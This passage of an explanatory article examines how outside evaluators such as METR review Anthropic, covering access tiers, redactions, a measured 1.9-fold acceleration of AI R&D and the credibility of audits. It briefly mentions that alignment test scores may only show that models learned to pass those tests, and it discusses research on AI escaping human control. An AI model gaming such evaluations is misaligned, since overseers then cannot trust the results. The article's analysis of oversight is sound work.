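| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Information for narrow investigations | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge |
| Third, so far only METR | Roughly what an employee would see | Much the same as the second level |

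Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. The company can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what was removed. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. For instance, a new training method may explain why a model is improving unusually fast.

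### METR's estimate and the Mythos 5.2 card

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, shows that this problem is hard to avoid. The assessment began before the embedded arrangement, and its looser redaction rules let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, released four days after the assessment was published, Anthropic said it had not reached its threshold for AI doubling the pace of its progress.

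METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It compared how fast that number had grown before and after October 2025. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that it now rises by 19. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

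This ratio measures faster progress from every cause, not only from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Roughly, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than double, but the calculation ignores any ways the causes may reinforce each other.

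Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than in messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

The two documents concern slightly different models. METR's data covered models up to the unreleased Model 4, which finished training in September or October. Mowshowitz identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3, which came just before Model 4, and thinks the two have similar capabilities. METR separately tested an early version of Model 3 for the card.

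Anthropic's estimate in the card, 1.88, was almost the same as METR's, so the disagreement is mainly about what to conclude from a number just under the threshold. Mowshowitz thought the threshold should count as reached if Anthropic could not rule out having reached it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

When Anthropic acknowledged the next day that it had met the threshold, it cited the wording of its framework, which applies if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" enough acceleration. The card and the later statement can both be accurate if Anthropic expected a doubling but had not yet observed one. But that expectation was enough to meet the threshold, so readers of the card needed to know about it.

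### A private report with more doubt than the public one

METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's August risk report because it could read a private version as well as the public one. The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

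METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one early indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

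This is the best evidence here that confidential review can work. Anthropic had not published a false number, so an outsider with only the public report could not have known how much uncertainty it left out. The omitted sentence also would not have helped a rival build a model.

### Why Cotra wants the evidence published

Cotra had argued in September that confidential checks can't replace public evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity, points out that an auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it. Research on whether AI systems might escape human control has produced neither. Companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and good scores on alignment tests may show only that the model learned in training to do well on those tests.

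She therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's safety work, which they find legally and socially hard to share in private. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from moving quickly, could contribute. Readers could also judge whether a review was careful or merely friendly to the company, which is hard to tell when only the verdict is published.

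Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to withhold some details. METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. METR's November report left out much more. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that the public would have to rely on its evaluators' judgement far more than was ideal.

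The best reply comes from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially valuable, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up too, which would increase the dangers that worried METR.

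McCandlish has a strong case for hiding the methods that make research faster. If AI development is already moving too quickly, publishing those methods as a warning would make the problem worse by helping every laboratory speed up. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from this secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced each redaction. His argument doesn't justify leaving out doubts about a threshold or address Cotra's point that the science is too young for readers to rely on one group's judgement.

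Another argument for accepting redactions is that Anthropic might otherwise have refused the review. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could then check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.

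### What makes an outside check credible

Access matters most when the evidence concerns models that nobody outside can use. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen one jump in capability and otherwise steady progress. The internal models made a lasting acceleration much clearer. METR received surveys and figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models, and the interviews excluded some sensitive subjects. In mid-October, while the assessment was still under way, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, who might be less frank if a manager were listening.

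Staff accounts also need checking. In a survey, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while METR estimated that the company's overall pace had about doubled. Both could be true if people finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for experiments to run. But a reviewer who had only the survey could have badly overestimated how much the company had sped up.

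The assessment took 11 weeks. METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, so a two-week review might have reached a different conclusion. Tests before a release are often much shorter. Help Net Security reported that METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and a group called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz thought METR's part of the card suggested that METR had run few tests, and some of its findings repeated what Anthropic had told it. Readers therefore learn little from a list of outside testers unless the card also includes how long each had and what it did.

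A paid auditor may favour a client for fear of losing it, even when nobody asks for a favourable result. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering, according to *Featured Research* on METR's website. METR would lose these benefits if a company withdrew them, though this is a weaker tie than a fee. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they review.

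The company still chooses its reviewers. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't choose its inspectors. A state could get closer to that arrangement by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

Favourable reviews are weaker evidence when the company can block unfavourable ones. Suppose ten evaluators review a company, four find serious problems, and the company approves only the other six reports. Every published review would then be favourable. Evaluators at Anthropic's first level need approval to publish, so readers should give their favourable reports less weight than METR's, at least until they know whether Anthropic has blocked any reports.

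METR is free to criticise Anthropic and has done so. In May 2026, it published both its original review of the company's February risk report and an updated one. It had found that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey of only 16 people, where one answer matters. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported it.
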